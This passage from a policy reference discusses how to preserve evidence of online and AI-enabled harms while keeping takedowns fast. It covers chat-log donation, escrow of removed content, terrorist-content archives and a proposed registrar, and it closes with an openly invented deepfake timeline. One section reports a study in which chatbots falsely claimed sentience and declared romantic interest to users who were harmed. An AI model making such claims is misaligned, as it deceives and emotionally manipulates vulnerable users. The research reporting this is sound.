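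OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while lawsuits over the model's answers were pending. Under US law, a company facing a suit must suspend routine deletion of relevant evidence, which should include the versions of the model that the plaintiffs' relatives used. But the duty applies only when someone has sued or is likely to, and a family that hasn't yet found the chats can't ask the company to save anything.

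To recreate the product, an investigator would need the hidden instructions, the safety filters, the user's saved memories and the software that chose which model answered each message, as well as the weights. A company could save all of these together whenever it changes a major product, and give each saved set a number that appears in the chat logs. A court could then match a conversation to the system that produced it.

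The Times case gives some idea of how outsiders might test such a system. OpenAI let the publishers examine its training data in a "sandbox", a closely controlled computer environment in a room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that a change the Times had requested had wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to rerun its searches.

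The party under investigation should not control the only copy of the investigators' work. For a stored model, a neutral expert could operate the test environment, record every test and keep the results, while the company kept its weights secret. Open-weight models are easier to investigate because anyone can download and store them, but investigators would still need the instructions and filters that a particular app had added.

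### Conversations that users give to researchers

Researchers can obtain private chats without a lawsuit through data donation, in which users download their chat history, remove anything they don't want to share and give the rest to a research team under agreed conditions. ChatGPT has an export function, and EU residents have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. Vetted researchers may eventually get access to some ChatGPT data under the DSA, but only to what OpenAI still holds.

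*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyzed donated chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories. The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as delusional thinking or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They used a language model to apply the codes to 391,562 messages and checked samples of the results.

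Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. These subjects may keep people talking, or long conversations may weaken a chatbot's safeguards. Developers can't tell from the logs which explanation is right, but the logs give them something specific to test, which a newspaper's account of the same people could not.

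The percentages don't measure how common such harm is, because everyone in the study had reported harm. There was no comparison group of unharmed heavy users, so a chatbot's claims to be sentient might be just as frequent in harmless romances. Participants contributed more than 20,000 messages on average, and a few very long histories can dominate a total. The study also included only people who had kept their chats, recognised that something had gone wrong and were willing to let strangers read about it.

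People who still believe what the chatbot told them are unlikely to volunteer their chat histories, and people who have died can't. An exported history leaves out chats the user has deleted, the company's safety flags and its hidden instructions to the chatbot. It may also contain secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part, so researchers have to protect their privacy too.

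A larger study could reduce some of these biases by recruiting users at random before anything has gone wrong and asking them to share new chats as they write them. But people would probably censor themselves, and very few would come to serious harm. If one user in 10,000 were seriously harmed each year, a panel of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of including even one such user in a year. For the rarest and worst cases, researchers will still depend on bereaved families, who can donate a log only if they can get it.

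## Which arrangements would keep removal fast and evidence available?

Whether the public can see something and whether a copy survives are separate decisions, so a company can meet the needs of both a woman who wants a fake nude taken down and a family that needs a dead son's chats. Only the decision about public access is urgent. A platform with 48 hours to act can hide an image within minutes, and its software can move the file to a locked store in the same operation. The decisions about who may open the file and when to erase it can wait until after the deadline.

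But someone has to hold the copy, and any holder could lose it, misuse it or refuse to share it. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Removal speed | Victim's control | Research value | Main risk of misuse | Cost | Independence from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform keeps a restricted copy | No delay | Whatever the law or the company allows | High, because the file and account records stay together | Staff snooping; reuse in products | Low for large firms | None |
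| An independent body holds it in escrow | No delay if the transfer follows the takedown | One body to ask, under published rules | High if platforms send everything | One large target for thieves | High | High, but platforms supply the files |
| Civil-society groups copy posts before removal | No delay | Little; she may never know | Good for public posts, but no logs | Security varies between groups | Falls on charities | High |
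| Victims hold their own evidence | Slower if she saves copies before reporting | Complete | Low | Someone gets into her phone | Falls on her | High |
| Only hashes and descriptive records survive | No delay | High, because no image remains | Good for counts and timing; useless for checking labels | Attacks on the hashes | Low | Depends on who writes the records |

Speed hardly separates the five. They differ most in who could hide the evidence and who could expose the victim.

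### Copies that the company controls

The company usually has the best copy because it has the original upload and its account details. In *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), a response to its Oversight Board, Meta says it keeps removed content for certain periods to allow appeals, and that investigators may often have time to request it. Meta also promised a consistent way of keeping possible evidence of atrocities for longer. But it offered the board a confidential briefing on the details and made no firm promise to publish them, so investigators can't plan their requests around the deletion date.

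In April of that year TRIAL International (2023), a group that helps victims of war crimes seek justice, had asked Meta for something stricter. It wanted Meta to preserve material automatically, without an outside request, under clear criteria, and to supply it, where appropriate, to courts and anyone else with a legitimate interest. Automatic preservation matters because a company that decides case by case can choose not to save material that embarrasses it.

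Meta's handling of scam advertisements shows how that could happen. Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, for frauds that included fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. According to a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents, carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find such ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later made searches show active ads by default, so ads it had already blocked no longer appeared.

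Meta's spokesman replied that this wasn't misleading, because the company was removing the ads from its systems altogether and fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. The deletions did protect some users. But if staff delete scam ads from the searches that regulators run, the results become a poor guide to the ads that regulators don't search for. A complete, locked copy of the removed ads would have let Japan's regulators see how many there had been without leaving any in circulation.

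Someone outside the company needs at least a list of the content it removed, because companies have a reason not to keep evidence against themselves. The usual remedy is a legal duty to preserve evidence, backed by fines. That is weak on its own because a regulator can't punish the loss of a file that nobody outside the company knew about.

### Escrow, and who may open the store

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds something and releases it only under agreed conditions. In November 2025, Gribanova proposed one for war-crimes evidence, as an amendment to the DSA. When a platform removed material that might show or describe war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide, a copy would automatically go into encrypted storage, whether the platform acted under its own rules or at a government's request. An independent UN body, comparable to the one that collects evidence on Syria,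 would decide which categories platforms had to preserve during a conflict. Platforms that didn't comply would face significant fines.

Four groups could access the store: accredited international tribunals, UN investigative bodies, the International Criminal Court, and national prosecutors handling serious international crimes. A government that had asked for the removal could not. Victims, journalists and researchers would also be excluded, although some of them might qualify under TRIAL International's broader test. Limiting access this way suits footage that could get a witness killed, but it would prevent anyone from using the store to study how well platforms moderate.

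Denying store access to the government that requested a removal only partly answers the objection that states would use the store to find their critics. National prosecutors are on the access list, and a prosecutor may work for the same state that wanted the post removed. Police could also seize servers inside their own country. It would be safer to require a court in another country to approve any request from officials of the state that wanted the removal.

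Gribanova's plan does not specify an operator or a deletion date, and it covers atrocities but not AI-enabled harms. It is also untested, so nobody knows how reliably platforms would send the right files. AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. It reports a complaint from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, that platforms, especially YouTube, were not cooperating enough.

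### What Tech Against Terrorism's archive has shown

The closest working example is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which collects the files itself rather than relying on platforms. Tech Against Terrorism, a partnership that the UN Security Council initiated, launched it in November 2020 with Canadian government support. Analysts and software find propaganda, check that it comes from a listed group, and email the company hosting it. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *TCAP Transparency Report*, TCAP sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies in the year to November 2022, and 82% of the content was offline when the report appeared. A second Canadian grant, in September 2022, paid partly for an archive of verified material.

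When Tech Against Terrorism wrote *Understanding Hash List Sizes*, that archive held 53,990 files and had allowed it to hash 213,512 pieces of content. The organisation also shares hashes with the industry database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members handle matches under their own rules (GIFCT, 2026). One organisation can therefore speed up removal and preserve the evidence, at least for a narrow category of content.

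A small team can also collect many records quickly. Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs* describes how a small team using keyword searches found and reported 10,000 web addresses in a month in late 2025. When the organisation published the figures, 26.3% were still online. Because it had already recorded the addresses, it could measure how often platforms failed to act as well as how often they removed the content.

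The archive is a less convincing model for research. The original plan was to give verified academics secure access, and Tech Against Terrorism's *Archive Database Research Portal* now offers the files to platforms and researchers. But the organisation measures its success mainly by counting files, hashes and alerts. These counts show its ability to collect material much better than they show whether outsiders learn from it.

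The archive's contents also reflect official lists of terrorist groups. In the 2022 figures, 95% of the addresses analysts submitted contained Islamist material. The organisation attributes this to differences in how groups spread propaganda, and it acknowledges that governments have listed far fewer violent far-right groups. A researcher using the archive to compare the two movements would partly be measuring governments' decisions about which groups to list. An archive of deepfakes would have the same problem if it accepted only the kinds a legislature had already banned.

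In early 2021, a few months after the platform's launch, Tech Against Terrorism commissioned a legal review of its possible liability for defamation, misuse of private information and terrorism offences. A public archive may also become another place to watch the propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism found that public archiving sites were among the services terrorists exploited most, and that they removed only 47% of the content it reported.

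Critics who fear that archives will become tools of surveillance can point to the same platform, which stores content and also alerts law enforcement to imminent threats. Its crisis policy lists three possible uses for saved footage of attacks: supporting prosecutions, widening the list of groups it covers, and training software to moderate content. All three are defensible for footage of a livestreamed massacre, but applying the third to intimate images would mean training a commercial filter on a woman's picture without asking her.

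A fixed deletion date prevents new uses of archived material by removing the files. This is better protection than the standard proposal, written rules on how people use the archive, because whoever wrote the rules can change them after the material has accumulated.

### What outsiders and victims can save

Groups can copy public posts without a company's permission unless they use its official research tools. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that Meta regularly sends researchers lists of posts that are no longer on its services. Researchers must delete their copies of those posts and certify the deletion, or lose access. TikTok still had a similar rule in January 2026, though researchers had 30 days between refreshes instead of 15. An archive of removed content therefore needs another source, such as a browser capture, and its own lawful basis.

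Independent collection works best for political deepfakes and scams, because their makers want as many people as possible to see them. It works badly for sexual deepfakes, because an outside group would have to search for the images and copy them without the victims' consent.

Users can sometimes supply posts that platforms have removed. In May 2021, researchers testing claims that Facebook was biased against Palestinian content asked Arab users for posts it had taken down. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) describes the form, which asked for the dates of posting and removal, the text as accurately as possible, and a link to any picture or a description of it. This was possible because Facebook let people view their own removed posts. The sample came from volunteers during a public campaign against the company, so it could show what kinds of posts Facebook removed but not how often Facebook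 made mistakes.

With deepfakes, that feature means the person who uploaded a fake nude may still be able to view it after removal, while the woman it shows has no copy unless she saved one. If either of them has access to the removed file, it should be her.

### Removal records without the content

An archive can also keep removal requests without keeping the content. Lumen, a database founded at Harvard in 2002, collects removal requests that companies such as Google choose to share. It held over 18 million notices at the end of 2021, according to Lumen's *About Us*. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* later put the total at about 35 million, with some 8 million more expected that year.

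The notices have exposed abuse of the removal process. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* describes how Eugene Volokh, a law professor, used thousands of court orders from the database to investigate people who had forged orders to make search engines remove content. Lumen reported that another notice revealed that India's government had told Twitter in January 2023 to block fifty tweets about a BBC documentary critical of the prime minister. Researchers did not need the original web pages or anyone's private account details to discover these practices.

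But Lumen can't verify a notice, and it often doesn't know whether the company acted on one. Because companies contribute voluntarily, a platform with no notices in Lumen may simply not share them. Lumen's *Researchers* explains that copyright notices normally keep the complainant's name and the web address of the material, because the notices would be of little use without them. If a victim's request to remove an intimate image were published with the same details, it would direct strangers to the image.

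Lumen has already faced a milder form of this problem. In 2020 it removed exact web addresses from the public versions of copyright notices, partly because people were using the database as a directory of pirated files. Members of the public can now open one full notice per email address every 24 hours. At that rate, reading 1,000 notices would take almost three years, so serious research depends on special credentials from Lumen's staff.

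An archive that is independent of the platforms can be just as unaccountable as they are. In Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations*, a journalist recounts asking Lumen, an archive of removal notices, for access to study one prolific sender. Lumen replied the next morning that her plans did not fit its goals, and didn't answer when she asked why. Its terms allow it to refuse access for any reason and describe no appeal. The story is one person's account, and Lumen may have had a good reason to refuse.

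Hashes reveal less than notices do, but services such as Take It Down rely on perceptual hashes, which are vulnerable to the attacks examined in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). Cryptographic hashes are safer to store, although someone who already has the exact file can confirm that it is on the list.

### A proposed combination

The rest of this section describes this reference's own proposal, which no law requires and nobody has tested. The platform would keep the removed file but couldn't open it, because an independent registrar would hold the key. The registrar would also keep a short record of the case, but no copy of the file. Regulators would fund the registrar through a levy on very large platforms, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its money.

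When a platform removes something, its software would do the following:

1. Hide the post from everyone, including the uploader.
2. Copy the file as the user uploaded it, with the caption, account details, view count and complaint times. If the company also runs the AI tool, add the prompt, the output and the model version.
3. Compute a cryptographic hash of the whole package and encrypt it with a lock that the registrar issues for that case. Only the registrar's matching key can open it.
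4. Send the registrar the hash and a short description of the case. The registrar adds a trusted timestamp and returns a case number.
5. Give the case number to the person who complained, and erase the unencrypted copies.

If the uploader appeals, the registrar unlocks the file for the reviewer and logs the viewing. Suspected CSAM follows the route that criminal law sets out and never enters this system.

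Because the platform stores the encrypted files and the registrar holds the keys, a thief who broke into only one of them couldn't view the images. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that any such store attracts thieves, but encryption doesn't stop an employee from copying a picture before the software encrypts it, or an approved viewer from photographing a screen. Logging each viewing helps reduce those risks, and storing fewer images for less time helps more.

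The registrar would also check each month that platforms keep the files, by picking case numbers at random, asking for the packages and comparing their hashes with its records. If a platform had lost 2% of its files, 200 checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. These checks can't detect a removal that the platform never registered. A victim who receives no case number can complain, but nobody complains about posts that a filter caught first. For those, the registrar could only compare its totals with the platform's entries in the DSA Transparency Database. Companies could still hide some evidence against themselves, though not as easily as now.

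Access would have four levels. Anyone could see a minimum public record. Registered researchers and journalists could search individual cases without names or content. Jihadology, a collection of jihadist material, admits people with university or government email addresses and makes exceptions for others. A similar check would be enough for this second level but far too weak for intimate images, because an email address doesn't show why someone wants to see them. Only vetted researchers could see a sample of the content itself, in a secure environment and for one project. Police, courts, regulators and victims' lawyers could obtain the file in a particular case if they had legal authority.

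The registrar would have to give reasons for a refusal, publish how many applicants it turned down and allow an appeal. For lawful speech removed at a government's request, the package would include the government's order but leave out the uploader's connection data, so that the government couldn't use the archive to identify the uploader. The government could still get account records directly from the platform.

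### How long to keep each kind of content

A single retention period would be too long for a fake nude or too short for an election video.

| Content | What the company keeps | Default deletion date | Who may open it | Say of the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfake | Video, account and spread | Two years after removal | Vetted researchers and journalists; courts | Can attach a correction, but can't demand deletion |
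| NCII of an adult | Image and related records | One year after removal, or 30 days after she asks | Her lawyer; police and courts with an order; researchers only if she agrees | Decides on research and early deletion, unless police or a court need the file |
| CSAM | Whatever criminal law requires | When the legal duty ends | Police and authorised hotlines | Can ask to be told of its use; can't halt an investigation |
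| Scam advertisement | The ad, the page it linked to, the payer and the targeting | Three years after removal | Anyone may see the ad with its links disabled; regulators and courts see the payer | A person whose face the scammers used can have it blurred |
| Chat log | A flagged or reported conversation, with the model version | Two years after the flag or report | The user or their estate; courts; researchers if the user donates it | Can delete ordinary chats at once, but not one under a legal hold |

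These periods are judgements, though past cases help to set some of them. The team that wanted TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election applied almost a year after the vote, and the Irish regulator rejected its application in February 2026. If the team had reapplied that day and TikTok had contested the request at every stage, the process would have lasted until about 10 October 2026. By then, a one-year archive would have held no posts from the campaign, but a two-year archive would still have held posts from its final weeks.

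A few months seems too short a time to keep chats, since nearly eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting in the Tumbler Ridge case. The two-year rule would apply only to conversations that the company's software or a person had flagged. Keeping everyone's chats for two years would preserve more evidence, but it would also mean storing millions of confessions and medical questions in case one was needed as evidence.

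Scam advertisements need the least secrecy. A fraudster has no good claim to hide a public advertisement, and if removed ads stayed visible with their links disabled, a company couldn't make its record look better by deleting them. The payer's details matter too. Carrier Management reported that a banned advertiser on Meta's services could sign up again, and investigators could use a shared bank card to connect the accounts.

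For adult NCII, the registrar would write to the victim about a week after the takedown and ask whether she wants to delete the image, keep it for her own case, or keep it and let approved researchers see it. If she didn't answer, it would stay locked for her own use for a year. The question shouldn't appear on the platform's removal form, because she would be in a hurry to get the picture down and the company would have an interest in steering her towards deletion. The 30-day wait before early deletion gives the registrar time to check that the request isn't from an abuser, who could pose as his victim to destroy the evidence.

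Letting victims decide would bias any research sample, as women who agree may differ from those who don't. Researchers could partly measure this bias by comparing the two groups in the records, which would cover both. Some bias would remain, but that is worth accepting to avoid showing a woman's picture to strangers against her wishes.

A platform that kept every victim's image for a year without a legal duty to do so would struggle to justify it under the GDPR, so the arrangement would need legislation. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much to require of small services. These services would struggle more with security, paperwork and liability for a leak than with the cost of storage, since a million five-megabyte images fit in five terabytes. The registrar could provide free software and a shared store for the encrypted files, run by a separate contractor who never received the keys.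 Even then, a forum with two volunteer moderators would need someone to install the software and answer the registrar's letters, so services below a certain size should have to preserve only content that someone has complained about.

Some sites are beyond the reach of any such duty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that one of the three forums they studied honoured no removal requests and had no procedure for making them. On another, 4chan, posts disappear within days, probably before a request could take effect. On such sites, the evidence survives only if the victim, the police or a specialist group records it first.

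### A sexual deepfake from request to deletion

In this invented case, someone posts a fake nude of a 25-year-old Irish woman on a very large platform at 20:00 on Sunday 28 February 2027. The platform applies the 48-hour US limit worldwide, and the proposal above is law in the EU.

| Date | What happens | Days since removal |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 09:00 | She asks the platform to remove the image | – |
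| 1 March, 11:00 | The platform hides the image, encrypts the package and registers the case | 0 |
| 2 March | A moderator confirms the removal; software blocks identical copies | 1 |
| 3 March, 09:00 | The 48-hour deadline passes | 2 |
| 8 March | The registrar writes to her; she later agrees to research | 7 |
| 1 June | A researcher applies to study how platforms handle such requests, and the registrar puts a hold on the sample | 92 |
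| 21 September | The regulator finishes vetting and sends the platform a reasoned request | 204 |
| 20 January 2028 | Mediation ends after the platform has contested every stage; access begins | 325 |
| 1 March | The default deletion date passes, but the hold keeps the file | 366 |
| 19 April | The researcher's 90 days end; the registrar destroys the key and the platform erases the file | 415 |

The platform takes the image down two hours after the request, and preserving a copy doesn't delay the removal. The moderator reviews the decision the next day. Because the image is already down, waiting for the review doesn't harm the woman, though the uploader would lose a day's visibility if the removal was a mistake.

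Under a 180-day rule like India's, the platform could have erased the image on 28 August, 24 days before the regulator finishes vetting. The researcher would then get nothing, even if the platform raised no objection. A fixed retention period *R* has to satisfy *R* ≥ *d* + *a* + *w*, where *d* is the number of days between removal and the researcher's application, *a* is the length of the access procedure and *w* is the time the work takes. A fully contested procedure takes about 233 days, so the files would have to be stored for at least that long even if someone applied on the day of removal and needed no time to look at them. In this example, *d* is 92 and *w* is 90, so the minimum is about 415 days.

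A hold extends storage only for the images in the sample, whereas keeping every image for 14 months would extend it for thousands of women whose pictures no researcher had asked to see. The hold has to begin when the researcher applies, because under the current procedure the platform receives no formal notice until vetting ends. Without the hold, this researcher would have had 41 days to work before the image expired.

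Holds could be used to keep images indefinitely, and a stalker could pose as a researcher to stop a victim's picture from being deleted. The proposal would therefore end a hold when the regulator rejects the application for access, and would limit holds on intimate images to 18 months unless a court orders otherwise. The woman pictured could also end the hold at any time by withdrawing her agreement to research. Applying for access would not by itself let anyone see a file.

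Forgotten backups often survive deletion, but destroying the key would make any remaining copy of the encrypted package unreadable. The researcher has no copy either, because they worked only in the secure environment.

What survives is the minimum record, which the registrar passes to incident databases after the takedown and updates when it destroys the key.

| Field | Final entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | Random, with no connection to the case number |
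| Harm | Sexual deepfake of an adult, one image |
| Service | Name of the platform |
| Month posted | February 2027 |
| Posting to complaint | 13 hours |
| Complaint to takedown | 2 hours |
| Views before takedown | 100 to 999 |
| Evidence of AI | Watermark detected; tool unknown |
| Decision | Removed on request, confirmed on review, no appeal |
| Preserved copy | Deleted April 2028 |

The record leaves out the woman's name, her town, the web address and the exact time of posting. It also leaves out the hash, because a former classmate with a copy of the picture could use it to find her entry. Databases would receive only yearly totals for CSAM and for incidents in a school or other small community where people there could guess who was involved.

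An editor could use this record to count the incident without waiting for a newspaper to report it, and to compare the platform's speed with its competitors'. While the copy existed, the last field would have shown anyone who doubted the entry the deadline for applying to check it. After April 2028, nobody can test whether the moderator was right about the picture, and a later researcher has to rely on the record and whatever the first researcher published.
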